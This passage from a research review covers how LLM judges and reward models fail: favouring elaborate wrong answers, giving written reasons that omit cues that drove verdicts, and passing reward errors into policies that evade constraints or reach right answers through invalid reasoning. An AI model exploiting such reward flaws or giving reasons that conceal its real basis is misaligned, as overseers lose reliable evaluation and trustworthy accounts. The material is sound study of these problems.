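The claim that the steps matter more than the question holds for some of the models. Removing the last half of the steps eliminated nearly all the benefit of both Skywork models. For the Llama outcome model, removing the question, the first half or the last half reduced the benefit by about the same amount. Without the last half, its benefit fell only from 10.4 points to 7.8, even though the input no longer included the final answer. The opening steps evidently contained enough information for the model to identify solutions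 that were likely to reach the correct answer.

All four models are small, date from 2024 and produce a score without first writing out any reasoning. The result may not carry over to reasoning judges. RM-R1, for example, solves a maths problem itself before it compares the candidates. It couldn't do this without the question, so deleting the question would probably hurt it much more than it hurt these models. With the question present, it could use its own solution to spot a candidate that had solved the wrong problem.

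### Correct and incorrect answers in three styles

Changes to length and formatting are easier to interpret than removing the question, because neither change can make a wrong answer correct. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) varied both in *RM-Bench* while keeping track of which answer was correct. The benchmark has 1,327 items: 529 on maths, 441 on safety, 228 on code and 129 on chat. For maths and code, they paired correct and incorrect attempts by GPT-4o, as in JudgeBench. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions.

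GPT-4o normally gives detailed answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. The researchers had it remove the formatting to make a plain detailed version, then summarise that version to make a short one. Correct maths solutions average 720 tokens in the formatted version, 500 in the plain version and 319 in the short one. Comparing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per item.

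| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The benchmark reports average accuracy separately for easy, normal and hard comparisons. A judge that went only by style, always choosing the more elaborate answer, would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that a judge that relied on substance would do well on all three.

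One chat item describes Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong answer is identical except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B barely penalized the error, scoring the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that 0.01-point gap is a 50.2% preference for the correct answer. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19 points, to 4.66.

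In 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested. Its accuracy was 89.0% on the easy comparisons, 74.7% on the normal ones, where the answers matched in style, and 46.6% on the hard ones, where the wrong answer was more elaborate. On the hard comparisons, the model's preference for elaborate answers roughly cancelled its preference for correct ones, so its accuracy was close to 50% even though it wasn't guessing. Style outweighed correctness in maths and code, where hard accuracy was 28.4% and 30.7%, and the model chose the more elaborate wrong solution about 70% of the time.

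SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model that the researchers used as a judge, scored 57.5% on the easy comparisons and 69.4% on the hard ones, which implies the opposite bias, a preference for plain, short answers. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, and the researchers checked whether this kept its judgments of correctness separate from verbosity. It did on safety items. In maths and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily because the model often didn't detect the error.

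A preference for detail can be reasonable. A short summary of a maths solution may leave out steps that a judge needs to verify it, and many users want a fuller explanation. But in the hard comparisons, the detailed answer is the wrong one. The styles also don't match perfectly in the chat part, where the wrong plain detailed answers average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so some of the preference for length remains even in the normal comparisons.

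### Style effects in 2026

Small reward models still depend heavily on style. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) trained several on the same 40,500 human preference pairs. A scalar reward model represents each token in an answer as a list of numbers, then has to condense those lists into one score. Some of the models used only the last token's list, some averaged the lists, and some used the paper's own method, also called AdaJudge, which refines the lists and mixes several ways of condensing them.

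| Starting model | How it condenses the answer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Last token | 93.1% | 73.9% | 34.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Average | 86.0% | 72.2% | 43.6% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | AdaJudge | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% | 71.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Last token | 79.1% | 60.2% | 34.7% | 58.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | AdaJudge | 92.2% | 66.0% | 21.1% | 59.8% |

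The first two models have the same overall score, but the one that uses the last token depends much more on style. With Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, AdaJudge raised the overall score by almost 2 points but lowered hard accuracy from 34.7% to 21.1%. A developer who looked only at the overall score would pick the version that more often prefers an elaborate wrong answer. Miao and colleagues trained on a single dataset, so these models don't represent the best scalar reward models available in 2026.

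*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing corrections for style consistently raised accuracy on the hard comparisons and lowered it on the easy ones. A simple length penalty would have this effect, because it lowers the longer answer's score whether that answer is right or wrong, without making the reward model any better at telling the two apart. The paper's own method intervenes on individual neurons when the model computes a score. It mostly avoids the loss on easy comparisons, but it slightly lowered hard accuracy for one of the reward models.

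Style affects the strongest general models much less. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 500 RM-Bench prompts at low reasoning effort. It chose correctly in 90.1% of the hard comparisons, so style can have reversed its choice in at most a tenth of them. JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities, chose correctly in 76.6%. Style probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since JEV also trails GPT-6 by 7 to 28 points on knowledge, code, maths and logic, where a judge has to work out the verdict.

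Style also made JEV's mistakes harder to detect from its confidence. Li and colleagues wanted to accept JEV's confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones to a stronger judge, which works only if its wrong verdicts have lower confidence. When both answers had the same style, a wrong verdict had lower confidence than a right one 84% of the time. This fell to 76% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the figure would be 50%.

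### Changes of wording that should not matter

RM-Bench counts how often a judge makes the wrong choice. A change of wording can also leave the choice intact but make the judge less sure of it. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, developed a statistical test for this. For each pair of answers, they use the Bradley–Terry formula to compute the reward model's confidence that the correct answer is better, once with the original wording ($M$) and once with the new wording ($M'$). The size of the effect is the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses:

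$$d = \frac{\text{mean}(M - M')}{\text{std}(M - M')}$$

Suppose confidence falls by 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02 on three pairs and rises by 0.02 on a fourth. The average loss is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.052, so $d$ is 0.77. The test estimates how often chance would produce a loss this large by flipping the signs of the four changes, because a harmless rewording should raise confidence as often as it lowers it. Of the 16 possible sign patterns, 3 give an average loss of at least 0.04, so the probability is 0.19. Four pairs are too few to establish an effect. With hundreds of pairs, the test uses a random sample of sign patterns and can detect much smaller losses.

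The researchers applied ten changes to 26 reward models. Five affect the question: extra quotation marks, extra spaces around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link, and typing errors. The other five affect the answers: synonyms, a longer version, Markdown formatting, a translation, and a longer formatted translation. For four of the changes, the table shows how many models had a significant loss of confidence.

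| Change | RM-Bench chat | RM-Bench maths | RewardBench 2 maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in the question | 11 of 26 | 7 of 26 | 3 of 26 |
| Web link after the question | 13 of 26 | 4 of 26 | 4 of 26 |
| Synonyms in the answers | 20 of 26 | 3 of 26 | 20 of 26 |
| Markdown formatting of the answers | 9 of 26 | 0 of 26 | 15 of 26 |

At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about one such result among 26 models, so the counts of 3 and 4 are weak evidence. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are generally robust in maths. Their results on RM-Bench maths support this, but their results on RewardBench 2 maths don't. Synonyms lowered the confidence of 20 models on the RewardBench 2 maths questions, as many as in chat. Each of the five changes to the answers also caused a highly significant loss for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best scalar model on those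 questions.

Some of that loss may be justified, because the rewording didn't always preserve the content. In one of the researchers' synonym examples, the original answer calls flæskesteg, a Danish pork roast, a "roast beef dish". The rewritten answer calls it roasted pork belly, which removes the error. If this was the wrong answer of its pair, a good judge should become less sure that the other one is better. In their example of a lengthened answer, the original correctly finds that the 23rd of a month is a Tuesday if the 1st is a Monday, but the longer version concludes that it is a Wednesday. The researchers don't say how often rewording changed the content, so the counts for changes to the answers could overstate the models' sensitivity to wording.

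The web link is a cleaner test because it is unrelated to the question and leaves both answers unchanged. In chat, it significantly lowered the confidence of half the models. Typing errors also leave the answers unchanged, but in a maths question a random error can change a digit and therefore the problem.

A loss of confidence often has little effect on the judge's choices. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, synonyms produced an effect size of 0.45 on RM-Bench chat without changing accuracy. On RM-Bench maths, the effect size was 0.23 and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. In best-of-N sampling, only the order of the scores matters, so such losses would rarely change the chosen answer. When training divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group, a loss that shrank all the gaps between scores by the same proportion would cancel out. A loss that was larger for some answers than for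 others would still distort the training signal.

The test sets cover chat, maths, code and safety, but have no separate section for explicit constraints. Fewer of the ten changes would be harmless for prompts with constraints. If the user allows 20 words, lengthening a sound 18-word answer may break the limit, and a judge that checks instructions should then have lower confidence in it.

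## Studies of the reasons judges give

A scalar reward model's score for the fraction answer may not show whether the model missed the length violation or detected it but hardly penalized it. When a judge writes out its reasons before the verdict, those reasons help researchers distinguish the two failures. If the reasons never mention the length, the judge probably missed the violation. If they mention it and the judge still prefers the answer, the judge gave the limit too little weight. Written reasons can also expose failures that accuracy hides, such as when a judge correctly rejects the fraction answer but does so for its lack of headings rather than its length.

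### Reasons that leave out a cause

The reasons a judge gives for a verdict may not be what produced it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) added cues about who had written an answer (a human, an expert or a language model) or when it was written. The cues influenced the verdicts of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the written reasons rarely mentioned them and usually credited the answer's content. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) measured how often swapping such cues changed the verdict and how often the reasons acknowledged the cues. It also found that judges relied on cues without acknowledging them.

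The rest of the reasoning may still matter to the verdict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint. Acknowledgment is also hard to measure, because a model may mention a hint only to reject it. In that study, human annotators confirmed only 36% of the acknowledgments that a small language model reported.

Written reasons are therefore better evidence that a judge detected an error than that it missed one. A judge that correctly describes an error has detected it, whether or not the error decided the verdict, but a judge that doesn't mention an error may have missed it or left it out.

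### Matching a judge's reasons to an expert's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of experts' reasons for preferring an answer a judge finds. They used 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two answers and explain their preference. The comparisons were divided equally among code, general conversation, science and engineering, and languages other than English. GPT-5 split each explanation into single points, keeping concrete criticisms and dropping vague remarks and duplicates. Each comparison has three to seven points, 4.4 on average. The researchers checked 93 of these lists by hand and found them faithful to the experts' explanations.

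The judge being tested lists its own reasons, usually five, before it gives a verdict. Another language model then pairs the two lists and scores each pair from 0 to 1. A pair gets 1 if the judge makes the same point with the same evidence, and 0 if the judge's point is missing, contradictory or too vague to locate the problem. Each reason can belong to only one pair, so a broad remark such as "A is less accurate" can't match several expert points at once. If the experts made $n$ points and $s_{ij}$ is the score for pairing expert point $i$ with the judge's reason $j$, the result is

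$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}$$

averaged over all comparisons.

In one comparison, a user asks for powerful ads for a product called Tips. The ads should say that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and they have a "count limit" of 100, which the experts took to mean characters. Answer A offers four ads with hashtags. None of them names Tips, and three exceed 100 characters, though only because of the hashtags. Answer B's ads are short and name the product but leave out the idea of playing in advance. The experts preferred B, as did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3.

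| Expert's point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Missed | Matched |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Missed | Matched |
| B leaves out playing in advance | Missed | Matched |

o3-mini matched none of the four points. It praised B's emojis and clear labels, and it gave B credit for a heading that describes the ads as under 100 characters. It didn't check the length of either answer. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write the heading above ads of any length.

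Of the 19 models tested, the best recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. o3-mini scored nearly 50% lower than o3, although the two chose the right answer about equally often. Gemini 3 Flash also scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro despite similar accuracy. The scores barely changed when a different language model matched the models' reasons to the experts' points. The models ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing comparisons by other annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

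The score can understate the quality of a judge's reasons, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the verdicts rest on bad reasons. A judge gets no credit for a real fault that the experts didn't mention, and a judge limited to five reasons can't match all seven points on the longest lists. Experts also differ in what they notice, so a second expert would probably score well below 1. The differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves.

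### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues call a correct verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Nothing in these experiments suggests that o3-mini was trying to deceive anyone, so "right for the wrong reasons" is a clearer description.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often judges reach the correct verdict but give a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3 and treated a critique as flawed if it didn't sufficiently match the human one. Among correct verdicts, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's had flawed critiques, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. In one example, a judge compares two answers on the causes of the French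 Revolution, calls both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human critic also preferred the first, but because the second contains historical errors.

The same study found very little invalid reasoning behind correct answers on MATH-500. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. A wrong derivation rarely produces the right number, but a judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by chance. The difference is smaller on harder maths problems.

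Their figures fit this explanation well. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 82% of the HelpSteer3 comparisons. Out of every 100 comparisons, about 21 of its verdicts were right but had flawed critiques, and 18 were wrong. Wrong verdicts almost always had flawed critiques too, so when Gemini's critique was flawed, its verdict was right in about 21 of 39 cases, or 54%. The same calculation for Claude gives 58%. Both judges did little better than chance when they didn't identify what had mattered to the human critic.

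Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent judges in *R-Align*. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons, then checked whether each judge's reasons included the decisive ones. The table omits Gemini 3 Pro, which would be compared with its own reasons.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
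| GPT-5 with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| RM-R1 (Qwen, 32B) | 75.1% | 32.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% |

Accuracy on HelpSteer3 varies by less than 6 points across judges, but the share of wrong reasons varies fivefold. The strongest models reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons much less often than small or specialised judges. The absolute rates depend on the reference and the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on HelpSteer3 is 12% in this study and 26% in the study that used human critiques.

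Lai and colleagues then used Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B as judges to train copies of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily under both. On outside tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. The two judges had nearly equal accuracy, so accuracy alone didn't predict the outcome. But they also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't establish that a judge's wrong reasons caused the decline.

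### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Where RM-R1's training rewarded only the verdict, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

The verdict reward is 1 if the judge picks the experts' choice and 0 otherwise. The reward for reasons is average precision, a search-engine measure that gives more credit for matches near the top of a list. For each matched reason at position $k$, the method calculates the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. It then adds these shares and divides by the number of expert points. If the experts made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the reward is $(1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42$. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the reward is $(1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16$. The verdict and reason rewards are multiplied, so the judge gets no reward for good reasons with a wrong verdict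 or for a right verdict with no matching reasons. The researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

| Starting model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasons × verdict | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reasons × verdict | 87.1% | 82.0% |

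Both models' coding scores improved on both benchmarks. On JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, the larger model went from 32 correct choices to 40, while its maths score stayed the same.

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, the verdict reward lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The two judges received nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% under the verdict reward and almost disappeared under the combined one. On creative writing judged by other annotators, the combined reward raised consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25, while the verdict reward lowered it to 0.17. Much of the gain on HelpSteer3 may therefore come from learning what its experts tend to mention.

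The researchers next trained a policy with each version of the larger judge and tested both policies on Arena Hard v2, a set of open-ended requests. On creative writing, the policy trained with the new judge scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the one trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1% respectively, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers attribute the creative-writing gain to constraints in those prompts, such as required elements and word limits, which a policy can evade more easily when trained with a verdict-only judge. That is plausible, but the benchmark's score doesn't count broken constraints separately.

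Wang, Wang and colleagues used a milder reward, in which a correct verdict earns 1 even if the reasons are wrong, plus a bonus if the critique matches the human one. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the bonus raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. A policy trained with this judge won 52% and lost 39% of its comparisons with a policy trained with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts.

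Both methods depend on human explanations, which are expensive, and language models are unreliable substitutes. In a test with 49 hand-labelled critiques, GPT-5 mini assessed 49% correctly on its own and 86% when given the main points of a human critique for comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict the bonus for comparisons without a human critique. Lai and colleagues used Gemini's reasons as the reference. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, their method lowered the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons on HelpSteer3 from 40% to 29%, while training on verdicts alone raised it to 47%. *Judging the Justification* (2026) introduces training that favors valid reasons that support the verdict, without using reference explanations. *RightDiff* (2026) rewards a judge for finding the right differences between the answers before it derives its criteria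 from them.

### Asking about one attribute at a time

A judge's free-form reasons depend on both what it detected and what it included in the explanation. In JudgeProfile, Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the verdict and the attributes separately. They had 21 judges pick the better answer in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources. They then asked each judge which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as detail, empathy or step correctness. They sent each attribute question as its own request and repeated it with the answers in the opposite order, for a total of 182.7 million requests. They call the attribute judgments "perception" and the importance of each attribute to the verdict "prioritization".

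When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one example, 8 judges preferred the first of two home-workout plans and 11 preferred the second. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the first more insightful. The judges apparently identified the same differences but weighted them differently.

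This agreement is much lower for correctness. The following figures cover all 21 judges, whose average is 83.6%. The 85.9% figure excludes two small models that chose the second answer about 80% of the time, regardless of which answer came second.

| Attribute | Agreement when judges chose different winners | Comparisons in which both judges gave a stable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 92.5% | 44.4% |
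| Harmfulness | 91.5% | 5.0% |
| Instruction adherence | 74.6% | 19.4% |
| Constraint satisfaction | 70.5% | 2.9% |
| Step correctness | 70.0% | 7.2% |
| Final-answer correctness | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% | 14.8% |

Judges answering at random would agree 50% of the time. Judges can easily tell which answer is longer, but they often disagree about which one is correct. Some of this disagreement is built into the comparison, because if correctness decides each judge's verdict, two judges who pick different winners will usually disagree about correctness. In that case, their verdicts differ because they detected different things, not because they weighted them differently.

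The high average depends on which comparisons the researchers counted. They included an attribute only when each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which happened in 22% of cases for the 19 judges with different winners. When they counted answers from a single order instead, agreement fell from 85.9% to 69.5%. By that count, judges across all pairs agreed on attributes about as often as on winners (76.5% and 76.7%).

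Several judges can also miss the same fault, so their agreement doesn't make them right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which JEV, the cheap commercial judge, was confidently wrong. Language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), when about 50% would be expected if their errors were unrelated.

### Changing the weights

If a judge detects the right differences but gives them the wrong importance, new weights should correct its verdicts. Cao and colleagues tested this by predicting the better answer from a judge's attribute judgments:

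$$P(A \text{ is better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})}}$$

Here $d_k$ is 1 if the judge finds more of attribute $k$ in A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no stable answer. The researchers fitted the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ to three quarters of each dataset's labels and tested them on the rest. They did not change the judge. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved on average.

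| Dataset | What the label favors | Judge's own verdict | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench sample | The correct answer, always the plainer one | 65.1% | 94.4% |
| MT-Bench | The answer people preferred | 62.1% | 78.5% |
| Nectar | The answer an AI preferred | 64.5% | 75.1% |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly the correct or compliant answer | 84.6% | 86.5% |
| IF-RewardBench | The more compliant answer | 54.7% | 56.6% |
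| JudgeBench | The correct answer | 73.2% | 70.9% |

The largest gain, on RM-Bench, is weak evidence that the fitted weights favor correct answers because they are correct. The researchers sampled only the RM-Bench comparisons in which the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is elaborate and formatted, so the weights could score well by favoring plainer answers without any check of correctness. Without RM-Bench, the average gain falls from 5.5 points to 4.0.

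Reweighting replaces a judge's overall verdict with a weighted sum of its attribute judgments. On JudgeBench, this lowered accuracy for 12 of the 21 judges, including most of the strongest. Kimi-K3 fell from 93.5% to 80.5% and Qwen3.5-9B from 80.5% to 64.3%. Weak judges often improved. For example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 50.6% to 66.9%. A strong judge probably reaches its verdict by solving the problem, and the weighted sum can fail to reflect that solution. Stable attribute judgments are also scarce on JudgeBench. When two judges chose different winners, both gave a stable attribute judgment in only 9% of the comparisons.

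### Missed faults and underweighted faults

Reweighting offers a rough way to tell whether judges miss a problem or notice it but give it too little weight. On MT-Bench, it removed about 43% of the disagreements with the human labels, so many of those came from weights that differed from people's. On IF-RewardBench, it removed only about 4% of the errors, and the judges remained close to guessing. New weights should have helped much more if the judges had noticed the broken constraints but given them too little weight. The test isn't conclusive, because the attribute questions ask about constraints in general, without a checklist, and one set of weights may not suit every instruction. But the result fits the low catch rates that Wen and colleagues found even when judges had a checklist.

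Cao and colleagues also looked for cases in which weights alone could explain a disagreement. They took pairs of judges that both gave stable answers on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them. These pairs still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% for pairs that disagreed on at least one attribute. The rate fell to 7.5% for pairs that agreed on at least 40 attributes, so some of the 14.5% probably comes from differences that the stable answers didn't capture. In another test, the researchers predicted each judge's verdicts after replacing part of its profile with another judge's. Replacing the weights lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 79.9%, and replacing the attribute judgments lowered it to 73.9%. They caution that the two changes aren't equal in size.

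A judge's activations, the numbers it computes while reaching a verdict, give evidence that doesn't depend on what it writes. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained small classifiers (probes) to predict the human label from the activations of 50 open judges. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the better-looking answer is the worse one, the judges' verdicts were right 45.6% of the time and the probes 84.6%. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%, so the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The activations evidently contained some information about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect.

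On JudgeBench, by contrast, the verdicts scored 54.5% and the probes 54.8%. These judges seem to have had little usable information about which answer was correct, though a probe could also fail because the information is in a form it can't read. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and Mukherjee and Sitaram stress that they did not establish whether the judges used it.

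No study measures exactly how often judges miss a fault and how often they notice it but give it too little weight. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that researchers often blame a judge's preferences for errors that come from limited knowledge or reasoning. The evidence here supports that warning for wrong answers and broken constraints, which judges appear to miss more often than they underweight. Underweighting accounts for more of the errors when a sound answer competes with a more attractive one, and in open-ended comparisons where judges see much the same differences as the human labelers but value them differently.

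## How errors in the reward pass to the trained model, in theory and in benchmark correlations

If preference labels rarely penalise a fault, the reward model's scores probably won't either. Training a policy on those scores can then turn a small reward error into a large change in behaviour.

### What a preference label leaves open

Liu, Shi and Sun explain that pairwise labels determine only the parts of a reward model that affect the gap between two scores. Suppose a reward model gives weight $w_c$ to correctness and $w_s$ to citing sources. In every training pair, the preferred answer is correct and cites sources, while the rejected answer does neither. The gap is then always $w_c + w_s$, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. A model with $w_c = 2$ and $w_s = 0$ fits the data as well as one with $w_c = 0$ and $w_s = 2$. But when a correct answer without sources is compared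 with a wrong answer that cites them, the first model gives the correct answer an 88% chance of winning, and the second gives it 12%.

Real datasets contain some pairs in which the two features differ, and the weights then depend on how people voted on those pairs. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on answers from models that search the web. Citations that supported a claim made an answer more likely to win (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A reward model fitted to these votes could predict them well by counting citations without checking whether they support the claims.

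People don't always vote this way. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, but length still changed the win rate by 21.4%. Length also affected votes on SciArena and Search Arena, though less than half as much on SciArena.

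### Errors that annotators miss

Annotators also overlook errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 5 and another marked ten types of error in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models answer more or less assertively, and checked 300 answers for each error type themselves. Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, especially in assertive answers. In hesitant answers, they reported more factual errors than in answers with a normal tone, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. The tone experiment suggests that part of this correlation comes from readers trusting a confident tone, though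 better answers may also sound more assertive.

More time and expertise don't solve the problem. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Language models still caught substantially more of the bugs that other contractors had inserted. The models' critiques also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless". However, the models sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. The inserted bugs were also harder to spot than ordinary ones, so the comparison doesn't give the miss rate for everyday labelling.

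A missed error does different damage depending on how the annotator chooses without it. Suppose annotators notice an error with probability $q$ and then prefer the sound answer. Otherwise they prefer the sound answer with probability $s$. The sound answer wins with probability

$$P = q + (1-q)\,s$$

and the Bradley–Terry model fits a score gap of $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. If annotators notice the error only 20% of the time and otherwise choose at random, $P$ is 60% and the sound answer scores 0.41 higher. The reward model still ranks the pair correctly, with a smaller gap. But if the faulty answer is more assertive and annotators who miss the error prefer it 70% of the time, $P$ falls to 44%. The sound answer then scores 0.24 lower, and more labels of the same kind would only make the reward model surer of the wrong ranking.

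### How optimisation acts on a wrong score

The effect of such a gap on the policy follows from the RLHF objective. For one prompt, the policy has to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$ that add up to 1 and maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drift. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so the expression in square brackets must be equal for all answers. Solving for $\pi$ gives the formula that Liu, Shi and Sun state for the best policy:

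$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \times e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

The best policy therefore multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by $e$ to the power of their score gap divided by $\beta$. Suppose the original policy reduces 16/36 correctly 95% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 5%. If the reward model scores the wrong answer 0.5 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of the wrong answer rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, from 1:19 to 7.8:1. The trained policy then gives the wrong answer 89% of the time.

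The table shows the wrong answer's final share for other gaps and for a heavier penalty.

| Score of the wrong answer | Final share, β = 0.1 | Final share, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 below the right answer | 0.04% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 below | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 above | 12.5% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 above | 89% | 12.5% |

A heavier penalty limits both the damage from a wrong ranking and the benefit of a correct one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the labels that favoured the sound answer 60% of the time would multiply its odds by 58, and the labels that favoured it 44% of the time would multiply the faulty answer's odds by 11. Careless annotators do limited harm if their misses are random, but a modest bias towards assertive answers can reverse what the policy learns.

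When a judge gives two answers equal scores, training leaves the odds between them unchanged, so the policy doesn't learn to prefer the worse one. The worse answer can still become much more common if both score higher than a third. Suppose a policy solves a problem soundly 5% of the time, reaches the right number through invalid reasoning 15% of the time, and gets a wrong number the other 80%. An answer key scores these 1, 1 and 0. After training with $\beta = 0.1$, the wrong numbers almost disappear, and the policy reaches the right number soundly 25% of the time and through invalid reasoning 75% of the time. Its accuracy rises from 20% to nearly 100%, but 75% of its correct answers use invalid reasoning both before and after training. Ding and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained on answer correctness alone.

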